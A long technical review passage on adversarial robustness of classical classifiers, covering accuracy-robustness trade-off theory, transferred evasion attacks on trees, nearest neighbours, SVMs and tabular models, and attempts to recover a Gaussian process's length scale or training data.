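For any classifier $f$, let $\mathcal E_0(f)$ be its ordinary excess risk, meaning its error on unaltered inputs minus that of the Bayes classifier. Let $\mathcal E_r(f)$ be its adversarial excess risk, which is its error under the worst attack minus the same Bayes error. Finally, let $B_r(f)$ be the probability that an input has a point with a different predicted label within distance $r$. Then

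$$\tfrac12\big\{\mathcal E_0(f)+B_r(f)\big\}\;\le\;\mathcal E_r(f)\;\le\;\mathcal E_0(f)+B_r(f).$$

If the classifier gives the same label to every input the attacker can reach, the attacker can't change the prediction, and only the ordinary error counts. If both labels are within reach, the attacker can always cause a mistake.

Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the Bayes classifier changes its label once, at 0.5. With $r=0.02$, 4% of inputs are close enough to the boundary to be at risk. The Bayes classifier has no ordinary excess risk, so its adversarial excess risk comes entirely from these inputs and is between 2% and 4%.

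### Erasing or keeping a small region

A trade-off arises when the Bayes classifier switches to the other class in small regions. Suppose $\eta$ dips below one half inside an interval of width $h$. How far it can dip depends on its smoothness $\beta$. For $\beta\le1$, $\eta$ changes by at most a constant times the distance to the power $\beta$, so the dip is at most about $h^\beta$ deep.

A classifier can give the region the same label as its surroundings, which raises the ordinary excess risk by about $h\times h^\beta=h^{\beta+1}$. Or it can keep the region's distinct label, which leaves inputs near the edges vulnerable and adds a loss of about $r$. Zhang and colleagues prove that, up to a constant, every classifier incurs at least the smaller of these two amounts.

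With $\beta=1$ and $r=0.01$, the losses from erasing and keeping a region are equal at a width of 0.1. Erasing a region 0.05 wide gives a loss of about 0.0025 and keeping it gives a loss of 0.01, so a robust classifier should erase it. Erasing a region 0.2 wide gives a loss of about 0.04, so the classifier should keep it. The length scale had a similar effect in the earlier example with three training points, where the classifier with $\ell=0.5$ kept an island around the middle point and the one with $\ell=2$ erased it.

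### How much smoothing robustness needs

Zhang and colleagues' classifier divides the input space into cells of side $h$, fits a polynomial to the labels in each cell, and predicts class 1 where the polynomial is at least one half. The side $h$ is the *bandwidth*, and a larger one means more smoothing. With $n$ training examples, $d$ features and equal smoothness in every direction, the best choice is, up to a constant,

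$$h\;\asymp\;\max\left\{n^{-1/(2\beta+d)},\; r^{1/(\beta+1)}\right\}.$$

The term in $n$ is the usual compromise between fitting the data closely and averaging out noise. The term in $r$ is the width at which erasing a region and keeping it give the same loss.

For a million examples with one feature and $\beta=1$, the usual bandwidth is 0.01. An attacker who can move inputs by less than 0.0001 doesn't change it. If the attacker can move inputs by $r=0.001$, the bandwidth should rise to about 0.032, more than 30 times the size of the attack. In regression, where a small change to the input can't flip a label, the corresponding term is only $r$.

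If $\eta$ is smoother in some directions than in others, the roughest direction determines how much error the attack adds, however smooth the others are. This is relevant to Gaussian process classifiers that use a single length scale for every feature. In a simulation where $\eta$ was rough in one feature and linear in the other, using a separate bandwidth for each feature noticeably reduced the error under small attacks but not large ones.

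Zhang and colleagues choose the bandwidth by counting how many held-out examples an attacker could get misclassified. In a simulation with 400 training examples, the advantage of this method over choosing by clean accuracy grew with the size of the attack, and it reduced clean accuracy only slightly. On breast cancer data with three features, their classifier had an average error of 6.4% across attack sizes from 0 to 0.08, compared with 6.8% and 7.0% for two adversarially trained neural networks.

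### What the robustness costs

Zhang and colleagues work out the lowest adversarial excess risk that a defender can achieve in the worst case while keeping ordinary excess risk to at most $\varepsilon$. This minimum also depends on how many inputs are ambiguous. They assume that the share of inputs with $\eta$ within $t$ of one half is at most a constant times $t^\alpha$, so a larger $\alpha$ means fewer ambiguous inputs.

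The table gives the attack's contribution to the risk for $\beta\le1$ and $\alpha\beta<1$, where $\beta$ is the smoothness in the roughest direction. The last column uses $\beta=1$, $\alpha=\tfrac12$ and $r=0.001$. All figures omit constants.

| Budget $\varepsilon$ | Attack's contribution | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tight: up to $r^{\beta(1+\alpha)}$ | $r^{\alpha\beta}$ | 0.032, for budgets up to 0.00003 |
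| Moderate: between the other two | $r\,\varepsilon^{-(1-\alpha\beta)/(\beta(1+\alpha))}$ | falls from 0.032 to 0.0056 |
| Loose: above $r^{\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)}$ | $r^{\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)}$ | 0.0056, for budgets above 0.0056 |

The classifier must keep nearly every small region when the budget is tight, but once the budget is loose enough to erase all the regions worth erasing, a larger one brings no gain. Giving up more accuracy increases robustness only between these extremes. A simulation with 3,000 examples showed the same pattern. As the budget grew, the risk stayed nearly flat, then fell, then became flat again.

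Zhang and colleagues' own example uses one feature, $\beta=1$, $\alpha=\tfrac12$ and an attack radius that shrinks with the amount of data, $r=n^{-1/2}$. The best ordinary excess risk is then of order $n^{-1/2}$. A classifier that must achieve this rate falls under the moderate budget, so its adversarial excess risk is of order

$$r\,\varepsilon^{-1/3}=n^{-1/2}\cdot n^{1/6}=n^{-1/3}.$$

Without the restriction, the best possible rate is $r^{3/4}=n^{-3/8}$. The ratio between the rates with and without the restriction is $n^{1/24}$, which grows without limit, but slowly. It is about 1.8 at a million examples and 3.2 at a trillion.

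At a million examples, $r$ is 0.001, as in the table. The most accurate classifier has an ordinary excess risk of about 0.001 and an adversarial excess risk of about 0.01. For the most robust classifier, both are about 0.0056. The robust classifier loses roughly as much clean accuracy as it gains in robust accuracy, which isn't worthwhile if attacks are rare. But the ignored constants could easily change this comparison.

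Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, ask whether accuracy and robustness inherently trade off when the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. They consider classifiers for which the probability of an input lying within $r$ of the boundary is at most $Kr$ for every $r$. Their algorithm produces a classifier whose error is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest in this class and whose boundary also has few inputs nearby.

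This result is consistent with that of Zhang and colleagues because the two use different standards of comparison. The best classifier in this class may be less accurate than the Bayes classifier, and that loss is the trade-off Zhang and colleagues measure. Lange and colleagues show that a learner needn't lose much more accuracy than that. Their algorithm is impractical, however, because its running time is the number of features raised to a power of roughly $K^2/\varepsilon^2$ or more, which is about 100 for $K=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$.

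### Training a kernel machine against attacks

The trade-off also shows up in experiments with kernel machines. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, train kernel regression models against an attacker who alters the kernel's internal representation of an input, not the input itself. For an attack of size $\delta$, the worst squared error has an exact formula:

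$$\big(|y-f(x)|+\delta\|f\|\big)^2.$$

Kernel ridge regression penalises the same measure of roughness, $\|f\|$, so training against a stronger attacker regularises the classifier more heavily.

The table gives results for predicting the age of abalone, a kind of shellfish, from eight measurements. The score is $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

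| Training method | No attack | $L_2$ attack, 0.1 | $L_\infty$ attack, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Adversarial, $\delta=0.01$ | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Adversarial, $\delta=0.1$ | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Most of the robustness can be gained while barely lowering the clean score. Moving from ridge regression to $\delta=0.01$ lowers the clean score by 0.01 and raises the score under the $L_\infty$ attack by 0.34. Raising $\delta$ to 0.1 improves the score under that attack by another 0.12, but it lowers the clean score by 0.18 and makes the model slightly worse against the $L_2$ attack. The $L_2$ attack permits a smaller change, since an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1 across eight features allows a Euclidean change of up to 0.28.

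The larger radius lowered the clean score on all five datasets that Ribeiro and colleagues tested. It improved the score under the $L_\infty$ attack on abalone, wine and pollution, but lowered it on diabetes and crime. A defender can thus regularise so heavily that the model loses accuracy both with and without an attack.

The formula also gives a guarantee for ordinary changes to the input. With an RBF kernel, training against an attack of size $\delta$ covers any input change of up to about $\delta$ length scales when $\delta$ is small. Ribeiro and colleagues list a larger distance, about $\sqrt\delta$ length scales, because their derivation omits a square root. The same reasoning shows that the slope of $f$ never exceeds $\|f\|/\ell$.

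This bound can make a long length scale look safer than a short one when the two are equally safe. In the two-point example, it guarantees that the boundary is at least 0.89 from the training point at $\ell=2$, but only 0.35 at $\ell=0.5$. The true distance is 1 in both cases.

### Why experiments can favour short length scales

According to Zhang and colleagues' result, stronger attacks require more smoothing, yet short length scales did better in several experiments on kernel classifiers. This is partly because the theory covers the worst possible attack, while much of the experimental evidence comes from gradient attacks, which can fail when the length scale is short. Zhang and colleagues choose their bandwidth by its accuracy under attack. Choosing a length scale this way would be risky with a gradient attack, because it might select the length scale that best hides the boundary from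 the attack.

The theory also assumes that the density of the data stays above some minimum everywhere in the input space, but images of digits occupy only a tiny part of their input space. A short length scale has its most distinctive effect far from the training data, where the score falls toward zero. Under Zhang and colleagues' assumptions, no point in the input space is far from the training data once the sample is large.

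The usual bandwidth also depends on the number of features. With 1,000 images of 784 pixels and $\beta=1$, it is $1000^{-1/786}$, or 0.99. That is almost the full range of every pixel, before any allowance for an attacker, so the rule doesn't help in choosing between $\ell=1$ and $\ell=8$ on digits.

A bandwidth differs somewhat from a length scale. In Zhang and colleagues' classifier, the bandwidth sets both how far a training point's influence reaches and how much noise the classifier averages out. In kernel ridge regression, the ridge penalty also helps average out noise, so a model with a short length scale can still smooth heavily where it has enough data.

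### When the classes are well separated

If the classes are far enough apart, a classifier can put its boundary in the gap between them, where small perturbations can't push inputs across it. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that standard image datasets usually have such a gap, and that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness seen in practice comes from current training methods.

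They call two classes *$r$-separated* if inputs from different classes are always at least $2r$ apart. For such classes they define

$$f(x)=\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,\mathcal X^-)-\mathrm{dist}(x,\mathcal X^+)}{2r},$$

where $\mathcal X^+$ and $\mathcal X^-$ are the sets of all possible positive and negative inputs. On a positive input the score is at least 1. Moving by $r$ changes either distance by at most $r$, so the score falls by at most 1 and can't become negative. The sign of $f$ is therefore always right, even when an attacker can move inputs by anything less than $r$. In the two-point example, $r=1$ and $f(x)=x$ between the training points, which is the line that the Gaussian process approaches at long length scales.

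Yang and colleagues measured the separation in the $L_\infty$ distance.

| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to another class | Smallest distance between classes, training set | Usual attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The SVHN figures leave out three duplicate or very noisy images out of 73,257, and Restricted ImageNet has a few similar exceptions. All the distances are more than twice the usual budget. But the argument doesn't cover every budget Grosse and colleagues used. Their one-step attacks went up to 0.4, while half the smallest distance is 0.37 on MNIST and 0.047 on SVHN, though their two-class tasks may have wider gaps than the full datasets.

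Yang and colleagues' results are compatible with Zhang and colleagues'. When the boundary lies in a wide enough gap in the data, both $\mathcal E_0$ and $B_r$ are zero, so the adversarial excess risk is zero. Zhang and colleagues' trade-off arises only when the classes overlap and there is data on both sides of the boundary with no gap.

The table doesn't prove that real classes are separated, because any finite dataset without duplicates has some gap between its classes, and collecting more data can only narrow it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't prove anything about the full distribution, but they argue that close pairs from different classes must be rare, since none appear in the test sets. They measured only images. Classes may be closer together in spam and malware filtering, where a short list of features can make a harmful file look almost the same as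 a harmless one.

The function $f$ also requires knowledge of every possible input of each class, which no learner has. The networks that Yang and colleagues trained show the effect of lacking it. On MNIST, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 60% to 97% in the smaller of two networks, with no loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 94% clean accuracy but 0% under attack. TRADES, the most robust of the standard methods they compared, reached 49% under attack but only 84% clean accuracy.

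The same TRADES network was right on 91% of its *training* images under attack, but this robustness didn't carry over to new images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised accuracy on test images under attack to 52%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise argues that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. For a defender with 500 or 1,000 examples, a robust and accurate classifier may exist but be impossible to find.

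### What changes if the attacker can only transfer?

These results all concern an attacker who finds the worst permitted change. A guarantee against that attacker also covers transferred attacks, but a proof that robustness must reduce accuracy doesn't necessarily apply to them, because a defender who faces a weaker attacker may need less robustness.

Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Xing and colleagues that suggests how large the difference could be. It covers random changes and an attack based on the true $\eta$, neither of which depends on the defender's trained classifier. For $\beta\le1$, such an attack adds only $r^{\beta(1+\alpha)}$ to the risk. In the worked case this is $n^{-3/4}$, well below the ordinary error of $n^{-1/2}$. At a million examples, the attack adds about 0.00003 to a risk of 0.001, so the defender can use the most accurate classifier with almost no increase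 in risk.

Real transferred attacks are probably more harmful than the one Xing and colleagues model, because their attacker doesn't use the input's actual label. This matters where the classes overlap. An input equally likely to belong to either class gets the wrong label half the time anyway, and an attack that ignores its true class doesn't change that. A malware author knows their file is malicious and can push it towards the harmless class every time.

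The surrogate may also have the same small regions as the target. Regions that come from a few odd training examples rarely match between models trained on separate samples, so removing one from the target does little to stop transferred attacks. If a region reflects a real pattern, a surrogate with enough data will have it too, and keeping it exposes the target to transferred attacks much as it does to white-box attacks.

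Nobody seems to have worked out the trade-off between accuracy and robustness for an attacker who knows the true label and has a surrogate but can't see the target. Even its direction is uncertain. As Zimmer and Karame's networks became less smooth, they became harder to fool with transferred attacks but lost clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues recommend making networks smoother to defend against the worst case.

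## Do trees, nearest neighbours and support vector machines behave the same way?

Some of the patterns seen with Gaussian processes also appear in other classifiers, including transferred attacks that do more damage than direct ones. Other patterns don't carry over. For example, steepness and curvature are almost uninformative for a decision tree, because its score is flat nearly everywhere.

In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) trained a convolutional neural network, logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier on the same 50,000 MNIST digits, then tested whether adversarial examples crafted on each one transferred to the others. For most of the surrogates, they used the fast gradient sign method with $\varepsilon=0.25$. For the support vector machine, they moved each image directly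 against the weights for its class.

The decision tree was the easiest target, with error rates from 47.20% to 89.29% depending on the surrogate. The neural network was the hardest, at 0.82% to 38.27%, and nearest neighbours was also fairly robust. The support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples crafted on logistic regression, and the tree misclassified 87.42%. Even a majority vote of all five classifiers got 44.14% of them wrong.

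These rates seem to count every wrong label, including those on digits that the target would have misclassified without the attack. The 0.82% is therefore probably not evidence of transfer, since Bradshaw and colleagues' hybrid network misclassified 0.7% of unaltered digits.

Trees were poor surrogates for other trees, although they were easy targets. When Papernot and colleagues trained five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 digits, examples transferred between logistic regression models at least 94% of the time and between neural networks at least 49% of the time, but less well between trees. The attack on a tree changes only the few pixels needed to reach a different leaf. In the main experiment, its changes were about a tenth as large as those of the other attacks (1.05% against 11.5%, summed over all pixels). Changes that small exploit one tree's thresholds, and another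 tree will have different thresholds.

A surrogate doesn't have to imitate a decision tree well to fool it. Papernot and colleagues trained neural networks to copy five classifiers' answers to queries. The copies agreed with the tree on only 49% to 63% of test digits, compared with 77% to 89% for the other four classifiers.

### Thresholds instead of gradients

A decision tree asks a series of questions such as "is pixel 300 brighter than 0.4?" and gives every input that reaches the same leaf the same label. Each leaf is a box in the input space, with a lower limit $a_j$ and an upper limit $b_j$ for each feature $j$. To move an input $x$ into that box, an attacker has to change feature $j$ by

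$$\delta_j=\max(a_j-x_j,\; x_j-b_j,\; 0).$$

The distance to the leaf is the largest $\delta_j$ under $L_\infty$, the square root of the sum of their squares under $L_2$, and the number of nonzero $\delta_j$ under $L_0$. The nearest leaf of another class may therefore depend on the norm. If reaching one leaf requires changing three features by 0.01 each and reaching another requires changing one feature by 0.5, the first is closer under $L_\infty$ and the second is closer under $L_0$.

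An attacker who can see the tree can work out how much the input must change to reach each leaf with a different label, then pick the smallest change, so the lack of a gradient doesn't protect the tree against a white-box attack. A random forest, which combines the votes of many trees, is harder to search because the attacker has to change several votes at once.

Demontis and colleagues used random forests of 30 trees as targets. On handwritten 8s and 9s, attacks crafted on most of their other models worked at small budgets. They looked inside the trees to find out why, and found a node that labelled an image as an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Pixels come in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so the node in effect tested whether the pixel was perfectly black.

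A dense attack crosses thresholds like this with almost no targeting. A Euclidean budget of 1, spread evenly over 784 pixels, changes each one by 0.036, which is 18 times the change needed at this node. The surrogate only has to push the pixel in the right direction, so the size of its gradient and the shape of its boundary don't matter.

The forests were much more robust on the Drebin malware data, where the attacker could add at most 30 of 5,000 features. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to sparsity, since an attack that changes few features is unlikely to affect every tree. That is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in their features. Drebin's are all 0 or 1, so crossing any threshold takes a full unit of change, whereas a tiny change can cross the threshold at 0.002. A sparse attack on the digits would show how much of the difference in robustness comes from the norm.

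### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the $k$ training points closest to an input and gives it their most common label. With two classes and an odd $k$, let $m=(k+1)/2$, which is the number of votes needed to win. Let $a$ be the distance from the input to the $m$-th closest training point of its own class, and $b$ the distance to the $m$-th closest of the other class. The classifier is right exactly when $a<b$. Moving the input by a distance $t$ changes $a$ and $b$ by at most $t$ each, so no attack can succeed unless

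$$t\;\ge\;\frac{b-a}{2}.$$

Classes that are far apart make $b$ large, and dense training data make $a$ small. Both help the defender.

Raising $k$ has an effect similar to lengthening a Gaussian process's length scale. In the earlier example, the training points are at 1, 2 and 3, with labels $+1$, $-1$ and $+1$. With $k=1$, an attacker starting at 1 reaches the middle point's region after moving 0.5, almost the same as the 0.48 for the Gaussian process with $\ell=0.5$. With $k=3$, the majority label is always $+1$, so the middle point's region disappears, as it did at $\ell=2$.

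Gaussian processes and nearest-neighbour classifiers behave differently far from the training data. The score of a Gaussian process with a short length scale shrinks towards zero until rounding error decides the label, which can be mistaken for robustness. A nearest-neighbour classifier still uses the closest training points, so it doesn't have this problem.

To attack nearest neighbours with gradients, Papernot and colleagues replaced the single nearest point with an average over the training set, weighting each training point $z$ in proportion to $e^{-\|z-x\|^2}$. This is an RBF kernel with a length scale of about 0.71, shorter than both length scales Grosse and colleagues used for digits. But dividing the weights by their total cancels out the kernel's overall fading with distance. The gradient then points from nearby images of the correct class towards nearby images of the others, which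 is the direction Han and Rubinstein's ratio attack is designed to recover.

The classifier's resistance to transferred attacks in that study probably didn't come from distance alone. A step of 0.25 per pixel can move a digit by 7, and the bound would rule out such an attack only if $b$ exceeded $a$ by 14, half the greatest possible distance between two images. More likely, the surrogates' steps pointed in directions that didn't help the attack. Papernot and colleagues used only $k=1$, so we can't tell from their results whether a larger $k$ would have helped.

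### Attacks that pass through hand-crafted features

Many older image classifiers work on a summary of the image rather than its pixels. One such summary, the histogram of oriented gradients, divides the image into cells and records how strongly the edges in each cell run in each direction. ("Gradient" here means a change in brightness across the image, not the input gradient.) One might expect such a coarse summary to filter out small adversarial changes.

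In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs. They crafted attacks on VGG16, a convolutional network, and gave histograms of the altered images to classifiers trained on histograms of clean images. Their main result is a relative accuracy loss of 16.6% to 59.1%, where a fall from 50% to 40% counts as a 20% loss. Both extremes come from one-step attacks with a budget of 4/255. The smallest loss was for nearest neighbours and the largest was for a support vector machine with an RBF kernel.

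The table gives the relative losses for each classifier. The ranges for 4/255 cover seven ways of computing the histograms, while the 8/255 figures use only one.

| Classifier | One-step, 4/255 | Projected gradient descent, 4/255 | One-step, 8/255 | Projected gradient descent, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours ($k=3$) | 17–56% | 9–38% | 74% | 52% |
| Decision tree | 38–51% | 31–40% | 58% | 43% |
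| Linear SVM | 25–41% | 14–26% | 57% | 34% |
| RBF SVM | 31–59% | 15–42% | 82% | 65% |

The one-step attack did more damage than projected gradient descent in all 32 comparisons. On VGG16 itself, projected gradient descent did more damage, cutting accuracy from 98% to about 1%, compared with about 18% for the one-step attack. Hsain and colleagues suggest that the longer search exploits details of VGG16 that are lost in the conversion to histograms. The conversion can't be the whole explanation, because the one-step attack also transferred better to AlexNet, a neural network that works on pixels. If the longer search overfits to VGG16, that would explain why it transferred less well in both cases.

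The losses are hard to interpret because the team measured accuracy on the images used to train the classifiers. This inflates a nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy before the attack, since each clean image has an exact copy in the training set. The next table compares these accuracies with cross-validated accuracy, measured on images held out of training, for one way of computing the histograms.

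| Classifier | Clean, held-out images | Clean, training images | One-step attack at 4/255, training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% |
| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% |
| Linear SVM | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% |
| RBF SVM | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% |

Nearest neighbours classified attacked training images more accurately than clean images it hadn't seen. Much of its reported loss may therefore have occurred only because the altered images no longer matched their stored copies, and random noise might have had the same effect. The RBF support vector machine lost 58% of its accuracy by the study's measure, but ended up only slightly below its accuracy on unseen clean images. The linear support vector machine had the smallest loss of the four classifiers, but the attack most clearly harmed it, because it had memorised almost nothing. An attack on unseen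 images might well hurt all four, but the study didn't test one.

The changes may also have been larger than stated. Hsain and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.83 between original and altered images as evidence that the 8/255 attacks are hard to see. For a photograph of ordinary brightness, changing every pixel by 8/255 should leave the similarity above 0.99. Either the team computed the similarity on something other than pixels, or the changes were several times larger than 8/255.

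How the histograms are computed also matters, and the effect varies by classifier. Normalising contrast over blocks three cells wide instead of one cut the one-step loss from 44% to 17% for nearest neighbours and from 58% to 31% for the RBF support vector machine, but raised it from 41% to 51% for the decision tree.

### Loans, web addresses and patients

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) uses data closer to what malware and spam filters handle, the applications that motivate much of this research. Its three datasets cover loan applications, phishing links and the survival of intensive-care patients. The targets include a random forest and XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

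The surrogates include two tabular foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, which are large networks trained in advance on artificial tables. They classify a new row by comparing it with labelled examples supplied alongside it. The attack combines gradient steps with a genetic search and keeps the altered rows realistic. Only the search applies to the tree ensembles.

The figures below are recall, the share of positive cases that the target still identifies, so a lower number means a stronger attack. They don't measure errors on the negative class. The last column gives the recall for each target under the most damaging of five ordinary neural networks.

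| Target and data | No attack | Direct attack | From the other tree ensemble | From TabPFNv2 | From TabICL | From the best neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, loans | 64.6% | 27.5% | 39.2% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 6.5% |
| Forest, phishing | 95.9% | 48.3% | 78.8% | 82.2% | 86.5% | 76.3% |
| Forest, patients | 49.3% | 11.0% | 33.6% | 29.0% | 27.7% | 11.9% |
| XGBoost, loans | 67.9% | 10.3% | 42.1% | 32.7% | 36.8% | 10.2% |
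| XGBoost, phishing | 97.4% | 16.3% | 63.0% | 53.1% | 61.3% | 46.6% |
| XGBoost, patients | 80.4% | 35.7% | 72.3% | 57.3% | 56.7% | 60.8% |

On the loan data, an attack transferred from VIME, a neural network, cut the forest's recall to 6.5%, while the direct attack cut it only to 27.5%. The direct search had evidently missed many evasions. This is the tree version of gradient masking, since the forest's flat score gives a search little to guide it.

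Using a surrogate similar to the target model helped surprisingly little. In five of the six rows, attacks made with either foundation model did more damage than attacks made with the other tree ensemble. On the loan and phishing-link data, attacks made with an ordinary neural network did even more damage than those made with the foundation models.

The foundation models also provide a test of how much the target's data are worth to an attacker. As with a Gaussian process, anyone who has the model and the labelled examples has the whole classifier. On the loan data, attacks crafted with the exact examples cut TabPFNv2's recall to 9.2%. With a fresh sample of the same size it was 32.6%, and with a tenth of the original examples 46.0%. On the patient data the three figures were much closer, at 30.8%, 35.4% and 36.9%. (Djilani and colleagues write that fresh examples worked better than the exact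 ones on loans, but their table shows the reverse.)

### Ballots

*Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (Acharya, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that decide whether a bubble on a ballot is filled in or blank. The team attacked seven neural networks and a linear support vector machine with a query-based attack that uses only the predicted labels and can change each pixel by up to 16/255. They then printed and scanned the altered bubbles, removed the scanning noise, and tested each model on the examples made for the others.

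The support vector machine misclassified between 13.4% and 27.6% of the examples made for the neural networks. It had misclassified none of the clean scans, so the alterations must have caused the errors. But these rates don't measure transfer in the usual sense, because six of the seven networks correctly classified all of their own printed examples. VGG16 was one of the six, yet the examples made for it produced the support vector machine's highest error rate. Printing apparently stopped the attack from working on VGG16 but preserved enough of the change to cause errors in a linear model.

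In the other direction, examples made for the support vector machine caused an error rate of 40.8% on CaiT, a transformer network, compared with 31.4% for examples made for CaiT itself. Again, an attack made on a smoother surrogate caused more errors than a direct attack.

The matrix row for a spiking version of VGG16, a network that passes signals as pulses, is best ignored because the network probably gave every example the same label. Its error rate is exactly 50% on the examples from every other model, and half the bubbles were filled and half blank.

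### Norms, features and the limits of transfer

Acharya and colleagues also attacked the support vector machine through a surrogate network trained on its outputs. Before the examples were printed, the $L_\infty$ attack caused 40% errors, the $L_2$ attack 21%, the $L_1$ attack under 1% and a one-pixel attack none. The attacks had unequal budgets, which weakens the resemblance to the contrast between dense and sparse attacks on random forests. On a bubble image of 2,000 pixels, the $L_\infty$ limit allows an $L_2$ change of 2.8 and an $L_1$ change of about 125, while the $L_2$ and $L_1$ attacks were limited to 2 and 20 respectively. With printed examples and a surrogate trained on scans, the $L_2$ attack was the most damaging, causing 13% errors.

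Grosse and colleagues' comparison of length scales has the same difficulty. The histogram study avoids part of it by giving both attacks the same $L_\infty$ budget, and switching attacks in that study made little difference to which classifier lost the most. With the histograms used for the second table above, the RBF support vector machine lost the most under both attacks and the linear one lost the least. Only nearest neighbours and the tree swapped places.

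Smooth surrogates did well on digits, loans and ballots, but their success depends on the data. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) estimates that the adversarial examples around an input span about 25 dimensions, and argues that two models' adversarial regions are more likely to overlap when those regions have more dimensions. It also describes a modified version of MNIST on which adversarial examples don't transfer between linear and quadratic models. If a linear surrogate and a curved target can rely on different features of the same images, a smooth surrogate may give the attacker a direction that has no effect on the target's output.

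## Does blocking one attack make another easier?

Grosse and colleagues argue that a length scale chosen to resist one attack may expose the classifier to another, so researchers should study attacks together. The length scale affects whether one-step or optimised evasion attacks transfer better, but a short one also tends to reveal the training data, and a long one tends to reveal its own value.

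The formal argument by Grosse and colleagues uses a secure classifier that accepts only inputs inside a ball around a training point. Evasion can't fool this classifier, but the preprint points out that someone who can add a single example to the training data controls the label of every input in a new ball. The classifier also reveals its data, since any input it accepts must be within one radius of a training point.

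### Recovering the length scale

In this test, the attacker knows that the target is a Gaussian process classifier with an RBF kernel and can read its outputs. They train their own classifiers at many length scales and choose the one whose outputs on held-out inputs are closest to the target's.

The two-point example shows why this can work when the attacker has the training data. With $c=e^{-2/\ell^2}$, the regression score at $x=3$ is

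$$m(3)=c+c^2+c^3,$$

which rises steadily with $\ell$. If a query returns 1.20, the length scale must be 2. Short length scales are harder to recover because the score is so small. To two decimal places, it is 0.00 for every length scale below about 0.61.

Grosse and colleagues trained 50 classifiers for each target, with length scales from 0.5 to 1.5 times the true value. The table summarises their results.

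| Attacker's training data | Short length scale | Long length scale |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the target's | Best match at or near the true value | Best match at or near the true value |
| Half the same | Close for 9s and 1s and banknotes, far too short for house numbers and PDF malware | Usually close, but no clear match for spam or house numbers, and far too long for Android malware |
| Entirely different | No clear match except on handwritten digits, where it is too long | Weak match, usually too long |

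The reported error in the estimates of long length scales is 0.6% to 0.8%, but the examples given are 17.28 for a true value of 16 and 2.16 for a true value of 2, which are both 8% too long. The search moved in steps of 2% of the true value, so the decimal point is probably misplaced and the range should be 6% to 8%.

The two versions of the study differ on how accurate the estimates of short length scales were. According to the conference paper, only the estimate for 9s and 1s was usable (1.04 for a true value of 1). The preprint reports that most estimates were as accurate as those for long length scales, but the one for house numbers was clearly less accurate (4.48 for a true value of 8). That estimate is only three steps from the bottom of the search range, so the best match may lie outside the range.

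The range is centred on the true length scale, so an attacker could always find it by guessing the middle. This makes the attack look easier than it is, because a real attacker would have to search much more widely.

Identifying the kernel type was easier. The attacker submits one input of all zeros and one of all ones, and guesses RBF if the output is close to 0.5, because an RBF classifier is uncertain far from its data. Otherwise, they submit ordinary inputs and guess a polynomial kernel if the outputs cluster near 0 and 1, or a linear kernel if they don't. This worked in most cases at both length scales, often with as few as ten ordinary inputs. On the banknote and house-number datasets, the attacker had to submit inputs filled with 10 or −10 to recognise the RBF kernel, and a defender could easily block such inputs.

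In the preprint, Grosse and colleagues tried to identify the kernel by comparing the target's outputs with those of classifiers trained with different kernels. This mostly failed, and they concluded that an attacker couldn't find the kernel. The later result shows that inferring security from one failed attack is risky.

### Inferring the training data

A membership inference attack tests whether a particular input was in the training set. Grosse and colleagues assume a strong attacker who already knows a large share of the training data. The attacker trains a random forest to distinguish members of the training set from non-members using the target classifier's outputs, then tests it on 50 other inputs.

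A short length scale could make this easier because the predictive variance rises more steeply around a training point, which makes the point stand out from its surroundings. In the two-point example, the variance at the training point $+1$ is zero for both $\ell=0.5$ and $\ell=2$. At $x=1.5$, it is 0.63 for $\ell=0.5$ but only 0.03 for $\ell=2$.

The results below are for an attacker who sees either the mean and variance or the latent mean.

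| Data | Short length scale | Long length scale |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Attack succeeds | Attack fails |
| House numbers | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| PDF and Android malware | Attack mostly fails | Attack succeeds |
| Spam and banknotes | Attack fails | Attack fails |

Only the handwritten digits fit the claim that a short length scale reveals the data and a long one protects it. On malware, the pattern is reversed. With 50 test inputs, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so weak attacks would be hard to detect.

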